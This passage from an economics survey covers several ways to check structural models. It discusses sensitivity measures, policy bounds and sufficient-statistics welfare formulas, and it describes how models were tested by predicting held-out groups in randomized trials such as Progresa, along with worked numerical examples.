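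Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, estimate the taste distribution along with the payoffs, modelling it as a mixture of several distributions of the kind used in logit models. In simulations where tastes did not follow the logit distribution, the standard logit model's counterfactual predictions could be badly wrong. When they re-estimated Gilleskie's model of doctor visits with their method, its predictions became more uncertain.

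### Sensitivity to the data used in estimation

Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed a different measure in 2017. It measures how much an estimate would change if one of the statistics used to calculate it were slightly different. Economists call these statistics moments.

If the bakers' ovens are worthless, their entry cost is

log(0.9/0.1) − log(0.2/0.8) = 3.58,

where 0.9 is the share of open bakeries that stay open and 0.2 the share of closed ones that open. Raising the first share by one percentage point raises the estimate by 0.11, and raising the second by one point lowers it by 0.06. A reader who thinks the survey missed some closures, and that only 89% of bakeries stay open, can subtract 0.11 without estimating the model again. This is the kind of correction that critics of structural work found so hard to make.

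The measure is accurate only for small errors. It also requires readers to express their doubts as changes in the moments, which is easy for missing records but hard for the shape of the taste distribution. Methods for small errors often assume that a researcher would notice a large error as data accumulate. Christensen and Connault point out that this does not apply to tastes in their models, because many taste distributions fit the observed choices however large the sample.

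### Can a range guide a decision?

Wide bounds can still help a government choose between options, which is often all it needs to do. A common objection is that bounds are too wide to be useful, and some of the ranges above are too wide to show how large an effect will be. But sampling error aside, Colombia could have picked the revenue subsidy from the middle column of the table without knowing which of the other two came second.

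The river wall is a harder case. Suppose maintaining it costs as much as the government would pay to keep 30% of bakeries from closing. With the widest range, ending maintenance would close between 9% and 86% of them, so the wall may or may not be worth its cost. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero predicts 9% and advises the government to end maintenance, but if the ovens are really worth 10, 69% of bakeries will close. A researcher who uses the wide range can see that the answer depends on the price of used ovens. After learning that dealers pay at least 8, she can recommend maintaining the wall.

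If she cannot reach any dealers, the government still has to decide. Manski suggests choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with what would have been best in hindsight. If the government keeps the wall and only 9% of bakeries would have closed, its regret is 21. If it gives up the wall and 86% close, its regret is 56. By this rule it should keep the wall. Someone who thought worthless ovens far more likely could reasonably disagree, but would have to justify that belief.

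A more serious difficulty is that researchers still choose the restrictions and the distance. McAleer, Pagan and Volker made a similar complaint about Leamer's extreme bounds. Christensen and Connault suggest making a distance easier to judge by reporting how badly the model would fit the data if tastes were logit and only the estimated payoffs had changed. In the bus example, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to an error of at most about 0.014 in the conditions the model has to satisfy, such as matching the observed replacement rates. Economic theory still does not determine which distance to allow. The ranges for the bus engines also depend on Rust's assumptions that maintenance costs rise in proportion to mileage and that the discount factor is 0.9999. If either assumption is wrong, the true gain could lie outside the ranges.

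## Welfare formulas that need measured responses but not a full model

A researcher can sometimes get a precise answer, rather than bounds, by following Marschak's maxim. Economists who study taxes and benefits apply the maxim by writing down a model of how people choose, deriving a formula for a policy's effect on welfare, and estimating only the responses in the formula. Chetty (2009), in *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis*, calls these responses sufficient statistics because they are the only estimates from the model that a researcher needs to calculate the welfare effect. He presents the method as a bridge between the structural and reduced-form approaches, since the formula comes from theory and the responses can be estimated from experiments.

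### Harberger's triangle

The best-known early example is a formula for the cost of a tax, which Arnold Harberger popularized in 1964. Suppose a bottle of wine costs c to make, however many bottles firms produce. The government charges a tax of t on each bottle and returns the revenue to consumers in payments that don't depend on how much wine each of them buys. If consumers have an income of Z and get a benefit of u(q) from q bottles, total welfare is

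W = [u(q) + Z − (c + t)q] + tq.

The bracket is what consumers have before the refund, and tq is the refund. A small rise in the tax makes consumers pay more for the bottles they still buy, which lowers the bracket by q per unit of tax. They also buy less wine, but this has no first-order effect on the bracket, because they had already chosen the quantity that made it as large as possible. Economists call this result the envelope theorem. The refund changes by q + t(dq/dt), so the total effect on welfare is

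dW/dt = t(dq/dt).

The last bottle a consumer gives up was worth c + t to her and cost c to make, so giving it up loses t.

Suppose people buy 100 bottles without a tax and two fewer for each unit of tax. A tax of 10 then lowers sales by 20 bottles and costs 100, the area of a triangle with a base of 20 and a height of 10. Raising the tax to 20 costs another 300 if the response stays the same. But the response may change as the tax rises. The table compares three demand curves with the same slope at a tax of 10, whose slopes change steadily after that:

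| Bottles lost per unit of tax, at a tax of 10 | Bottles lost per unit of tax, at a tax of 20 | Cost of raising the tax from 10 to 11 | Cost of raising the tax from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20.5 | 217 |
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 300 |
| 2 | 3 | 21.5 | 383 |

At a tax of 10, the marginal cost is 20 per unit of tax for all three curves. A researcher who has measured only the response at 10 can therefore predict the cost of a small rise quite well, but not the cost of doubling the tax.

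If the tax has already been set at both 10 and 20, she can do better. Suppose she knows that people bought 80 bottles at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one. The loss on each of the 20 bottles no longer bought was between 10 and 20, so the total loss was between 200 and 400, whatever the shape of the demand curve between those points.

The formula also works when people have different tastes, because only the total response matters. Someone who stops drinking wine because of a tiny tax rise was already nearly indifferent to buying it, so she loses almost nothing by stopping. Chetty shows that the formula still holds when the tax changes the prices producers charge, because these changes move money between producers and consumers without altering the total. But the researcher then has to measure the whole market's response, including the effects of the new prices. If she compares a few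 taxed shops with their untaxed neighbours, she will measure a different response.

### Unemployment benefits

Martin Baily derived a similar formula for unemployment insurance in 1978, and Chetty later showed that it holds in a wide class of models in which people save, borrow and look for work over many years. In the simplest version, a person either has a job or is unemployed, and those with jobs pay a tax that funds the benefits. The net gain from another dollar of benefits is

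G = [u′(c_u) − u′(c_w)] / u′(c_w) − ε/e.

Here c_u is what she consumes when unemployed, c_w is what she consumes when working, and u′ is how much she values an extra dollar at each level of consumption. The probability that she has a job is e. The elasticity ε is the percentage rise in unemployment when benefits rise by 1%, including any effect of the higher tax. G is measured in dollars of wages.

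The first term is the value of moving a dollar to a time when a worker needs it more. The second is the cost of the extra unemployment. In the model, a person looking for work ignores that other people's taxes pay for her benefits, so she searches less than would be best for everyone. The researcher doesn't need to know how much people can borrow or how much their relatives help them, except as these affect consumption and unemployment.

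Jonathan Gruber applied the formula to American data in 1997. He estimated that consumption would fall by 24% after a job loss if there were no benefits, and that each ten percentage points of the old wage replaced by benefits made the fall 2.8 points smaller. With benefits at half the wage, the fall is 10%. He needed a measure of risk aversion to convert this fall into the first term. If risk aversion is 2, a 10% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 20% more. With 95% of people in work, raising benefits is then worthwhile only if ε is below 0.19. Gruber used an existing estimate of the unemployment response and concluded that, with risk aversion below 2, raising benefits above about half the wage would cause substantial losses.

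Gruber calculated that the optimal unemployment benefit was close to zero. Chetty considers this a misuse of the formula because it assumes that the responses Gruber measured when benefits were near 50% of wages would be the same with almost no benefits.

Economists have found other ways to measure the first term. Severance pay and unemployment benefits both let a jobless person take longer to find work, but only benefits stop when she finds it. If an extra dollar of severance pay reduces her search by 3 units and an extra dollar of benefits reduces it by 13, the difference of 10 comes from the incentive to stay unemployed. In the model, an extra dollar is then worth 3/10, or 30%, more to her when she is unemployed than when she is working. Chetty used this method in 2008 and found a small gain from raising benefits, which suggested that the existing level of about half the wage was nearly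 right. Robert Shimer and Iván Werning instead used the lowest wage an unemployed person would accept. If higher benefits raise that wage by more than they raise her taxes, she is better off. They found a large gain, but warned that the available estimates of how benefits affect acceptable wages were questionable.

In a model to which all three formulas apply, they must give the same answer if the data are accurate. But Gruber found a loss from raising benefits, Chetty a small gain, and Shimer and Werning a large gain, so either some of the inputs are wrong or the model is. Gruber's answer, for example, is very sensitive to risk aversion, and estimates of risk aversion vary widely between settings. Researchers who avoid estimating a full model can therefore still disagree about whether to raise or lower benefits.

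### When the formula leaves something out

The envelope theorem requires people to choose what is best for them, but Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers respond less to a tax added at the till than to one included in the posted price. Suppose our wine drinkers buy two fewer bottles for each unit added to the price but only one fewer for each unit of tax. A tax of 10 then cuts their purchases by 10 bottles, as a price rise of 5 would, so the next bottle they give up is worth only 5 more than it costs to make. Harberger's formula gives a marginal loss of 10, twice the correct figure. The researcher can fix this by measuring the response to prices as well as the response to the tax, if she assumes that shoppers respond to prices correctly.

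Martin Feldstein's work on income tax shows the risk of not checking such assumptions. People can respond to a higher tax rate by working less, choosing an easier job or hiding income. Feldstein showed that a researcher need not separate these responses if people balance costs against benefits for each. At a tax rate of 40%, someone will give up $10 of pay if the extra leisure is worth just over $6 to her, and will spend just under $4 on an accountant to hide $10. Either choice costs society about $4, so the response of taxable income is enough to calculate the welfare loss. From tax returns around the American reform of 1986, Feldstein concluded that raising another dollar from high earners could cost as much as $2 in lost welfare, though later studies found smaller responses.

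But if people limit how much income they hide because they fear a fine, the fine is a transfer to the government, not a loss to society. Suppose raising a 40% tax rate by one percentage point lowers taxable income by $100, with $20 from reduced work and $80 from hidden income. Feldstein's formula gives a loss of $40. If hiding a dollar uses up 10 cents of real resources, the loss is $16, with $8 from reduced work and $8 from hiding income. Yuriy Gorodnichenko and his colleagues studied a large cut in Russian income tax rates and estimated the resource cost of evasion by comparing people's reported incomes with their spending. The cost was small, so Feldstein's formula substantially overstated the tax's harm.

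Taxes on other goods also affect the loss. If each extra unit of tax on wine leads people to buy one more bottle of beer, and beer carries a tax of 5, the marginal loss at a wine tax of 10 is 10 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 15, not 20. Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams argued that earlier applications of Harberger's formula to taxes on goods were wrong by about a factor of ten because they ignored the tax on wages. Chetty concedes that a properly specified structural model would have avoided this mistake, but he also cites simulations by John Shoven and others in which Harberger's formula, with demand treated as a straight line, came close to the results of a complete model of the economy.

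*Sufficient Statistics Revisited* (Kleven 2020) extends the formula to cover all such distortions. For each good, the researcher starts with the tax, subtracts any harm or adds any benefit that buyers ignore, and multiplies the result by the change in purchases, then sums over goods. If each bottle of wine does 4 of harm to other people, the marginal loss in the example with beer falls from 15 to (10 − 4) × 2 − 5 = 7. The taxes are public, but the harm may be harder to estimate than the responses. For example, economists may agree on how much top earners respond to taxes and still disagree about whether their extra effort creates wealth or only takes it from others.

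In principle, the researcher also needs to know how each tax change affects the quantity of every good in every period. For a permanent income tax, for instance, this includes how much people work over their whole lives. No data set is rich enough, so researchers assume that most of these effects are zero or that many goods face the same tax. A structural researcher can instead estimate a few preference parameters from short-run changes, such as the temporary pay rise for the Zurich messengers, and use them to calculate the lifetime response, but the result will be wrong if her formula for utility is wrong.

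### Large reforms

In a large reform, the response may change as the tax changes. Kleven shows that the total effect is well approximated by the average of the marginal effects before and after the reform, multiplied by the size of the change. This gives 200 instead of 217 in the table's first row, and 400 instead of 383 in the last. But it requires knowing the response at the new tax, which nobody has yet paid.

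Most researchers assume that the elasticity stays constant. Even then, multiplying the initial marginal effect by the size of the reform can produce large errors. Kleven calculates that if a sales tax rises from 10% to 30%, the true loss is almost 80% larger than this simple estimate. If an income tax falls from 50% to 30%, roughly the cut high earners got in the 1986 reform, the true gain is about 30% smaller than the estimate. Correcting for the changing tax is easy, but a constant elasticity is itself an assumption about the shape of people's preferences, so Kleven concludes that workable versions of the method are structural.

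Structural economists object that elasticities depend on the policy in force. The elasticity of taxable income, for example, depends on how easily people can hide income, so it will probably fall if the government closes loopholes. Dylan Moore cites several studies that find this elasticity varies substantially with features of the tax system. Attanasio and Blair (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, add that each question needs its own statistic, which may not apply elsewhere. A researcher who has derived a formula for the level of unemployment benefits needs a new one if the government asks how many weeks the benefits should last, whereas a structural researcher could change the number of weeks in her model.

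The difficulty is greatest when economists use a formula to find the best possible policy. Emmanuel Saez showed in 2001 that the best top income tax rate τ satisfies

τ/(1 − τ) = (1 − g)/(aε),

where g is the value the government places on an extra dollar for top earners compared with a dollar of public spending, a describes how quickly the number of people thins out at higher incomes, and ε is the elasticity of their taxable income with respect to the share they keep after tax. In the United States a is about 2. If g is zero, an elasticity of 0.25 implies a top rate of 67%, and an elasticity of 0.5 implies 50%. The formula requires the elasticity at the best rate, but a government that now charges 40% can measure it only at 40%.

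To find the best rates for everyone else, Saez needed more structure. He assumed a constant elasticity, worked out the distribution of skills from the distribution of incomes, and solved the resulting model, which gave marginal rates of 50 to 80%. Chetty has less confidence in these figures than in the top rate because they depend on stronger assumptions. He still recommends choosing a structural model that matches the measured responses when predicting the effects of policies far from existing ones.

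One defence of the simple formulas is that governments usually adjust existing policies by modest amounts. In the wine example, a rise from 10 to 11 costs between 20.5 and 21.5 under all three demand curves. Chetty points out that an estimate accurate only at the current policy still shows which way to change it. Kleven replies that real reforms are never infinitely small, and that we would have little interest in them if they were. The defence is convincing for a change of one or two points in a tax rate that has often varied. It is much weaker for reforms like that of 1986, and it does not apply to a programme that has never been tried.

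### The marginal value of public funds

Economists also use measured responses to calculate the marginal value of public funds, which lets them compare policies as different as tax cuts and school spending. It is the amount recipients would be willing to pay for a policy, divided by the policy's net cost to the government, which includes changes in later tax payments and benefit claims.

Suppose the government slightly lowers the wine tax from 10. Per unit of tax cut, consumers save 80 on the bottles they already buy. The government loses this 80 but collects 20 from the two extra bottles they buy, so its net cost is 60 and the ratio of benefit to net cost is 80/60, or 1.33. The 20 is the marginal loss from Harberger's formula. Now suppose a training course costs $1,000 per person, participants would pay $900 for it, and they later pay $400 more in tax. The net cost is $600, so the ratio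 is 900/600, or 1.5. The course therefore delivers slightly more per dollar than the tax cut, although a government might still prefer the policy with the lower ratio if it helps poorer people.

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated the ratio for 133 American policy changes over half a century, using existing estimates of their effects. They found that it was generally between 0.5 and 2 for policies aimed at adults, and much higher for policies for children's health and education. Many of the children's policies paid for themselves through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments later.

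These figures describe past policies. Kleven warns that researchers can use the total response to a reform to judge only that reform, or a new one that repeats or reverses it. If a government raised unemployment benefits and shortened how long people could claim them, the combined response would not show what either change would do alone. To find out, a researcher has to estimate the response to each change separately and assume those responses will be the same under the new policy.

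## Predicting randomized experiments that were left out of estimation

A randomized trial can measure an effect and also test a structural model. The researcher estimates the model without data from one of the trial's groups, predicts how that group behaved, and compares her prediction with what happened. Economists call the data she sets aside a holdout sample.

Predicting the treatment group's behaviour with a model fitted to the control group is harder than fitting data the researcher has already seen, because the two groups faced different rules. A model that only describes behaviour under one set of rules will mispredict behaviour under the other. Because a lottery assigned people to the groups, both have the same mix of tastes and circumstances, apart from chance differences. If the model predicts badly, the error therefore probably comes from the model, whereas an error in predicting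 behaviour in another city or decade could arise because the people were different.

As far as Todd and Wolpin know, David Wise was the first to run such a test, in 1985. He used an experiment that offered rent subsidies to randomly chosen low-income families. Wise estimated a model of housing demand from the control families alone, forecast how the subsidy would affect the families offered it, and compared his forecast with the measured effect. Other researchers did not take up the idea for about twenty years.

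Economists had already compared models with experiments in the 1970s, when American researchers ran trials of a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws it as the family earns more. With a guarantee of $4,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, for example, a family earning $3,000 receives a payment of $2,500. In 1987 Gary Burtless summarized many comparisons between the trials and estimates from non-experimental data. Working hours responded somewhat more to tax rates in the non-experimental estimates than in the trials.

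These comparisons could show that two kinds of evidence disagreed, but not which was wrong. The trials had design problems, so economists did not assume that the trials' results were better. As far as Todd and Wolpin know, no one estimated a model on one experimental group and used it to predict another, so a disagreement could also reflect differences between the people studied.

### Predicting Progresa from families who received nothing

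In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003, final version published in 2006), Todd and Wolpin returned to Wise's idea with data from Progresa. The Mexican government had randomly assigned 320 of the trial's 506 villages to start receiving payments in 1998 and kept the other 186 as controls. Monthly payments ranged from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 225 pesos for a boy and 255 pesos for a girl in ninth grade.

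Todd and Wolpin studied families without land, because a model of families with land would also have to explain farm production. They had data on 1,362 landless families in the control villages and 1,949 in the treatment villages. They estimated the model on the control families' choices in 1997 and 1998 and the treatment families' choices in 1997, before the payments began. They held out the treatment families' choices in 1998.

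In their model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child between 6 and 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. The parents care about consumption, the number of children, how much schooling the children get, and having children at home to help. They get extra satisfaction when a child completes sixth or ninth grade. Secondary school is less attractive if it is far away, and children may fail a year. The family cannot save or borrow. The model includes three types of family, which differ in ways the researchers can't observe directly, such as how much they value schooling.

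Schooling was free, so Todd and Wolpin relied on differences in the wages that children could earn, as in their matching method. They illustrate this with a simpler model of one child, in which attending school is worth α pesos to parents on average, with a standard deviation of σ. If the child could earn w, the probability that he attends is

1 − Φ((w − α)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of b has the same effect as lowering the wage from w to w − b. Suppose α is 6,000 pesos a year, σ is 4,000 and the wage is 8,000. Without a subsidy, 31% of children attend, and with a subsidy of 2,000, 50% do.

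To estimate α and σ, the researcher needs to know how attendance varies with wages among families with similar tastes. Todd and Wolpin assumed that the distance to the nearest city affects children's wages but not how much parents value having them at home. This assumption could fail, for example if parents in remote villages need more help around the house.

The full model was too large to solve exactly. A couple's future depends on the ages and sexes of their children, and in each of 30 fertile years they may have a boy, a girl or no child. That gives about 200 trillion possible histories, even before counting schooling. Todd and Wolpin calculated the value of the future at 2,500 combinations of circumstances in each period and approximated the rest statistically.

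They then added the subsidy to the budgets of the treatment families and predicted their choices for 1998. The table compares these predictions with the trial:

| Children | Actual attendance with subsidy | Predicted attendance with subsidy | Measured effect (percentage points) | Predicted effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
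| Boys aged 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls aged 12–15, behind in school | 71.4% | 72.3% | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind in school | 71.6% | 72.9% | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

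Each measured effect is a range because it can reasonably be calculated in three ways. Among girls aged 12 to 15, attendance in treatment villages in 1998 was 7.9 points higher than in control villages and 11.5 points higher than in the same treatment villages a year earlier. Subtracting the 1.2-point rise in control villages over that year from the second figure gives 10.3. The predicted effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin made separate predictions for the control families in each year and for the treatment families in 1997.

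For children aged 6 to 11, nearly all of whom attended anyway, the predictions were within two points of actual attendance.

### Where the predictions missed

The predicted attendance rates for boys look very accurate, but the predicted effects are too large. Todd and Wolpin calculated these effects by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the subsidy instead gives an effect of about 11 to 12 percentage points for both sexes, near the top of the measured range for girls and far above it for boys.

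The model underestimates how many boys go to school without a payment and overestimates how many more go because of one, and these two errors cancel each other out. It predicts that about 65% of the boys in the treatment villages would have attended in 1998 without the subsidy, but 72.5% of boys in the control villages did attend.

But the trial did not measure the boys' response precisely either. It compared 262 boys in treatment villages with 182 in control villages, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, even before allowing for similarities between boys in the same village, so the data are compatible with an effect of ten points. Todd and Wolpin also report that when researchers included families with land, the measured effect on boys was larger, and similar to the effect on girls. The model's prediction for boys may therefore have been more accurate than it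 appears from the small sample.

The predictions were worst for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. Attendance in this group was 7 points lower than predicted for girls and 8 points lower for boys. Among all children aged 14 and 15, the prediction was 6 points too low for girls and 4 too high for boys. (The girls' figures by age do not average to the figure in the table, so at least one of them is probably a misprint.)

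The test also assumes that control families did not expect to join the programme later, as they eventually did. If they had expected to, some might have kept their children in school to be ready for the payments, and this would have appeared in the estimates as a taste for schooling. Todd and Wolpin rely on officials' accounts that interviewers took care not to tell these families about the programme. They add that the model fits the control villages about as well in 1998 as in 1997, when families could hardly have known about it.

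Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias used a much simpler model, in which families consider only the present year and decide about each child separately. Todd and Wolpin report that it also reliably forecast the effects of Progresa and of a similar programme in Ecuador. A trial that measures attendance after a year can therefore support the claim that families respond to money, but it does little to confirm a model's assumptions about how they plan for the distant future.

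### Payment schedules that no trial tested

Todd and Wolpin used their model to predict the effects of programmes that Mexico had not tried, including the redesign that drops payments for the early grades. The table gives predictions from the 2003 version for families who face each policy throughout their married lives:

| Policy | Average years of schooling, girls | Average years of schooling, boys | Cost per family (pesos) |
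|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Actual payments | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
| Payments only for grades 6–9, 43% higher | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
| Actual payments doubled | 7.30 | 7.44 | 59,956 |
| Bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year without conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

According to the model, the redesign would raise schooling by about a quarter more than the actual programme did, at slightly lower cost. An unconditional payment would have about a fifth of the programme's effect and cost nine times as much.

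Payments for the early grades are less wasteful than they look because, in the model, parents use the money to keep older brothers and sisters in school. Dropping these payments without raising the others would therefore reduce the programme's effect on schooling by about 30%, though it would not change the effect in families with one child.

The trial supports these predictions only indirectly, because it included just one payment schedule. The redesign also depends on how children who have finished primary school respond to larger payments, and the model overpredicted attendance for those who were behind in school. The good results for girls aged 12 to 15 as a whole are therefore less reassuring about the redesign than they seem.

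Todd and Wolpin's parametric model can make predictions that simpler methods can't. They also compared predictions from their matching method with Progresa's results, but that method works only for children who have a match. With a formula for utility, a researcher can predict the effect of doubling the subsidy, if she trusts the formula for subsidies that far outside the data.

### Using both groups to estimate the model

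In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) estimated a model of school choice on the treatment and control villages from the same trial together, so they had no experimental group left to predict.

They wanted to avoid assuming that a peso of school grant has the same effect as a peso less in child wages. A family may value extra money differently depending on whether the child is at school. Suppose cutting a child's wage by 100 pesos raises attendance by one percentage point, but a grant of 100 pesos raises it by two. A researcher with data only on wages will predict half the grant's effect. One who also has data on families with the grant can estimate the two responses separately. For the same reason, data on recipients can reveal the stigma of claiming a benefit.

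Estimating on both groups also makes the estimates depend less on wage differences between villages, which may be correlated with differences in tastes. The government assigned the grant by lottery, so families with and without it should have the same tastes on average.

Using both experimental groups to estimate a model weakens the test of its predictions. Attanasio and colleagues report that their model replicates the programme's effect well, but they had used that effect to estimate the model. A researcher could first hold out one group, check the model's predictions for it, and then estimate the model again with all the data. She would still need to start with a model that she can estimate from one group alone.

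Attanasio and colleagues also found that Progresa raised children's wages, because fewer children were looking for work. Todd and Wolpin held wages fixed when they predicted the trial's results. Higher wages would lead some children to return to work, so holding wages fixed may explain part of their error for boys, who do more paid work than girls. In a separate simulation, Todd and Wolpin found that a 25% rise in child wages would cut the programme's effect on years of schooling by 15% for girls and 31% for boys.

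Both models predict that moving money from primary to secondary school would have a large effect, and their predictions for a doubled subsidy are similar. This is reassuring because the models differ a great deal. In Attanasio and colleagues' model, for instance, parents don't weigh one child's schooling against another's. But both teams used data from the same villages, and neither could compare its prediction with a trial of the new schedule.

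### Teachers and cameras

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan estimated a model on the treatment group and used it to predict the control group's behaviour, the reverse of the usual procedure. Todd and Wolpin describe the study in their survey. In rural India, where many teachers were often absent, a non-governmental organization randomly chose 60 of 120 schools for a new pay scheme in 2003. Teachers in those schools had to be photographed with their pupils at the start and end of each day by a camera that recorded the date and time.

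A teacher who came for 20 days in a month received her basic pay. She gained 5% for each extra day and lost 5% for each day short of 20, up to a loss of 50%. Teachers in the other schools received the basic pay however often they came, though their employer checked on them once a month and reminded them that it could dismiss them for excessive absence.

Under the scheme, what a teacher earns for a day's work depends on how many other days she works that month. Suppose the basic pay is 1,000 rupees and five working days remain. A teacher who has already worked 15 days gains 50 rupees for each further day. One who has worked only five will get 500 rupees whether or not she works the remaining days, so she has no financial reason to come. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan therefore used a dynamic model of a teacher's daily decision whether to work.

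Duflo, Hanna and Ryan estimated the model on the schools with cameras, then removed the bonuses and penalties from it and predicted attendance in the other schools. They could not remove any separate effect of the cameras, so if being watched had itself made teachers come more often, the model would have predicted too much attendance in the schools without cameras. The predictions were accurate, so the researchers concluded that the cameras had little effect beyond making the payments possible.

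This is a sensible reading, but an accurate prediction could also result from two errors that cancel out, as with the Progresa boys. The researchers also used the control schools to choose among several versions of their model, two of which predicted about equally well. Those schools were therefore no longer a fully independent test of the version they chose.

They then searched for the cheapest scheme that would produce the same attendance and calculated that it would cost 22% less than the original. The 2003 trial did not test this scheme, but a government could check the saving by running it in other schools.

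### When spending on food moved the wrong way

Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio used a demand model to predict how Progresa's payments would affect what families in Mexican cities bought. Food is usually a necessity, which means that as a family gets richer, it spends more on food, but food takes up a smaller share of its budget. An Engel curve relates that share to total spending. Angelucci and Attanasio estimated Engel curves from families who had not received the programme, and the curves implied that the payments would lower food's share.

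The share of spending that went to food rose, although the Engel curve predicted a fall. Suppose a family spends 1,000 pesos, 60% of it on food, and then receives and spends another 200 pesos. If the Engel curve predicts a share of 58%, food spending should rise from 600 to 696 pesos. If the share in fact rises to 62%, the family spends 744 pesos on food. The model correctly predicts an increase in food spending, but the actual increase is 50% larger. Angelucci and Attanasio also studied foods rich in protein, on which families spend a larger share as they get richer. The model correctly predicted a rise in that share, but the actual rise was larger.

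The government had not assigned the programme at random in the cities, so this failure is less clear evidence against the model than a failure in a trial would be. Recipient families might have changed their spending for other reasons. But Angelucci and Attanasio got the same result when they matched similar families and when they compared changes over time. They also estimated the Engel curve for recipient families before and after the programme began. The policy had substantially changed the curve's parameters, which they had treated as a description of stable preferences.

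Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that the parameters changed because the programme paid mothers. The Engel curve treats a household as one person with one set of preferences. But if mothers care more about food than fathers do, giving them more of the household's income will shift its spending towards food, even though nobody's tastes have changed. To check this, they looked at households headed by single women, where there is no husband to bargain with, and found that the parameters did not change.

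The explanation fits the evidence well. Progresa also required mothers to attend nutrition classes, which might have changed what they bought, but single mothers would have attended them too. Still, Angelucci and Attanasio proposed their explanation after the prediction had failed. They could test it more firmly by estimating a model of bargaining between spouses and using it to predict the effects of a programme that pays fathers.

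### Mixed results from welfare trials

Randomized trials of welfare reforms have also exposed bad predictions. In the 1990s, welfare recipients in Minnesota and Vermont normally lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar they earned. Both states ran trials in which some recipients lost only 62 cents in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont. In 2018 Choi estimated six versions of a model of work and welfare on Minnesota's control group, and some versions fitted the group's behaviour very well.

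The models then failed to predict the trials' results. People in Minnesota's treatment group worked substantially fewer hours, whereas the models predicted a small fall or a rise. In Vermont, the models predicted that more people would claim welfare, but the number did not change. Differences between the two states' job markets could explain the errors for Vermont, but not those for Minnesota, where both groups lived in the same state. Choi concluded that a model can fit the data used to estimate it well and still predict badly.

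A Canadian trial offered a temporary earnings supplement to long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work within a year. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith fitted a model of job search to the control group. The model predicted very well how quickly the treatment group moved from welfare into work in British Columbia, but in New Brunswick it predicted a faster move than occurred. Adding the treatment group to the data changed the estimates for New Brunswick but not for British Columbia, as we would expect if the model was wrong only in New Brunswick.

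Sebastian Galiani, Alvin Murphy and Juan Pantano had more success with a housing trial in Boston. Some poor families received rent vouchers they could use anywhere, and others received vouchers they had to use in low-poverty neighbourhoods for the first year. The researchers estimated a model of where families choose to live from the control group and the families with restricted vouchers. The model successfully predicted the moves of families with unrestricted vouchers. But this test was easier than Choi's in one respect, because the researchers had already seen how families respond to a voucher.

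### Why withhold data at all?

Holding out half of a trial makes estimates less precise. Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin asked in 2016 when doing so could be worthwhile. Todd and Wolpin write that they know of no other paper that formally justifies the practice.

For an honest Bayesian, it is wasteful. She judges a model by its marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to the data before she saw them, averaged over the parameter values she thought possible. If y₁ is the control group's data and y₂ the treatment group's, this is

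p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁).

The second factor measures how well the model predicts the treatment group from the control group. A holdout test uses only this factor, so it discards the evidence about the model in the first. The formula also penalizes needless complexity, because a model that allows for many possible results must give each of them a low probability.

But the calculation works only if the researcher chose her assumptions before looking at the data. Suppose attendance rises in eight of ten villages. A researcher who initially considered every success rate equally likely gave this exact sequence a probability of 1 in 495. A second researcher sees the results first, then claims he had always expected a success rate of 80%. His model gives the sequence a probability of about 1 in 149, so his theory appears better by a factor of more than three, even though he simply took the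 80% from the results.

Schorfheide and Wolpin imagine a government that has run a trial of one subsidy and wants to predict the effects of others. It hires two modellers and rewards the one whose model performs better. If both see all the data, each has a reason to adjust the model until it scores well. Withholding some of the data stops them from tuning their models to that part, but leaves them with less information. In Schorfheide and Wolpin's numerical example, the government does best by withholding half the sample and showing the modellers only the treatment group or only the control group. In practice, the best split depends on how much the modellers would otherwise tune their models, which the government can't observe.

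Structural researchers tune their models. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that they chose the exact form of their utility function partly by how well it fitted the data. This is hard to avoid, since economic theory does not specify the form, and it is a good reason to judge their model on the treatment group.

### A short and selective record

These tests are still few. The tables in Todd and Wolpin's 2023 survey list two dozen studies that combine structural models with trials or similar evidence. Half compare the model's predictions with data left out of estimation, and only eight of those use a randomized experiment. Todd and Wolpin describe one of the eight, Choi's, as a clear failure, and the Canadian study as a partial one.

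This success rate may overstate how often such models predict well. A researcher whose model fails may revise it until it succeeds, or abandon the project, and journals may be less willing to publish a model that fails. Suppose researchers ran 20 tests and half succeeded. If they published every success but only two of the failures, ten of the 12 published tests would be successes. Eight tests of such different programmes are too few and too varied to reliably estimate how many failures are missing.

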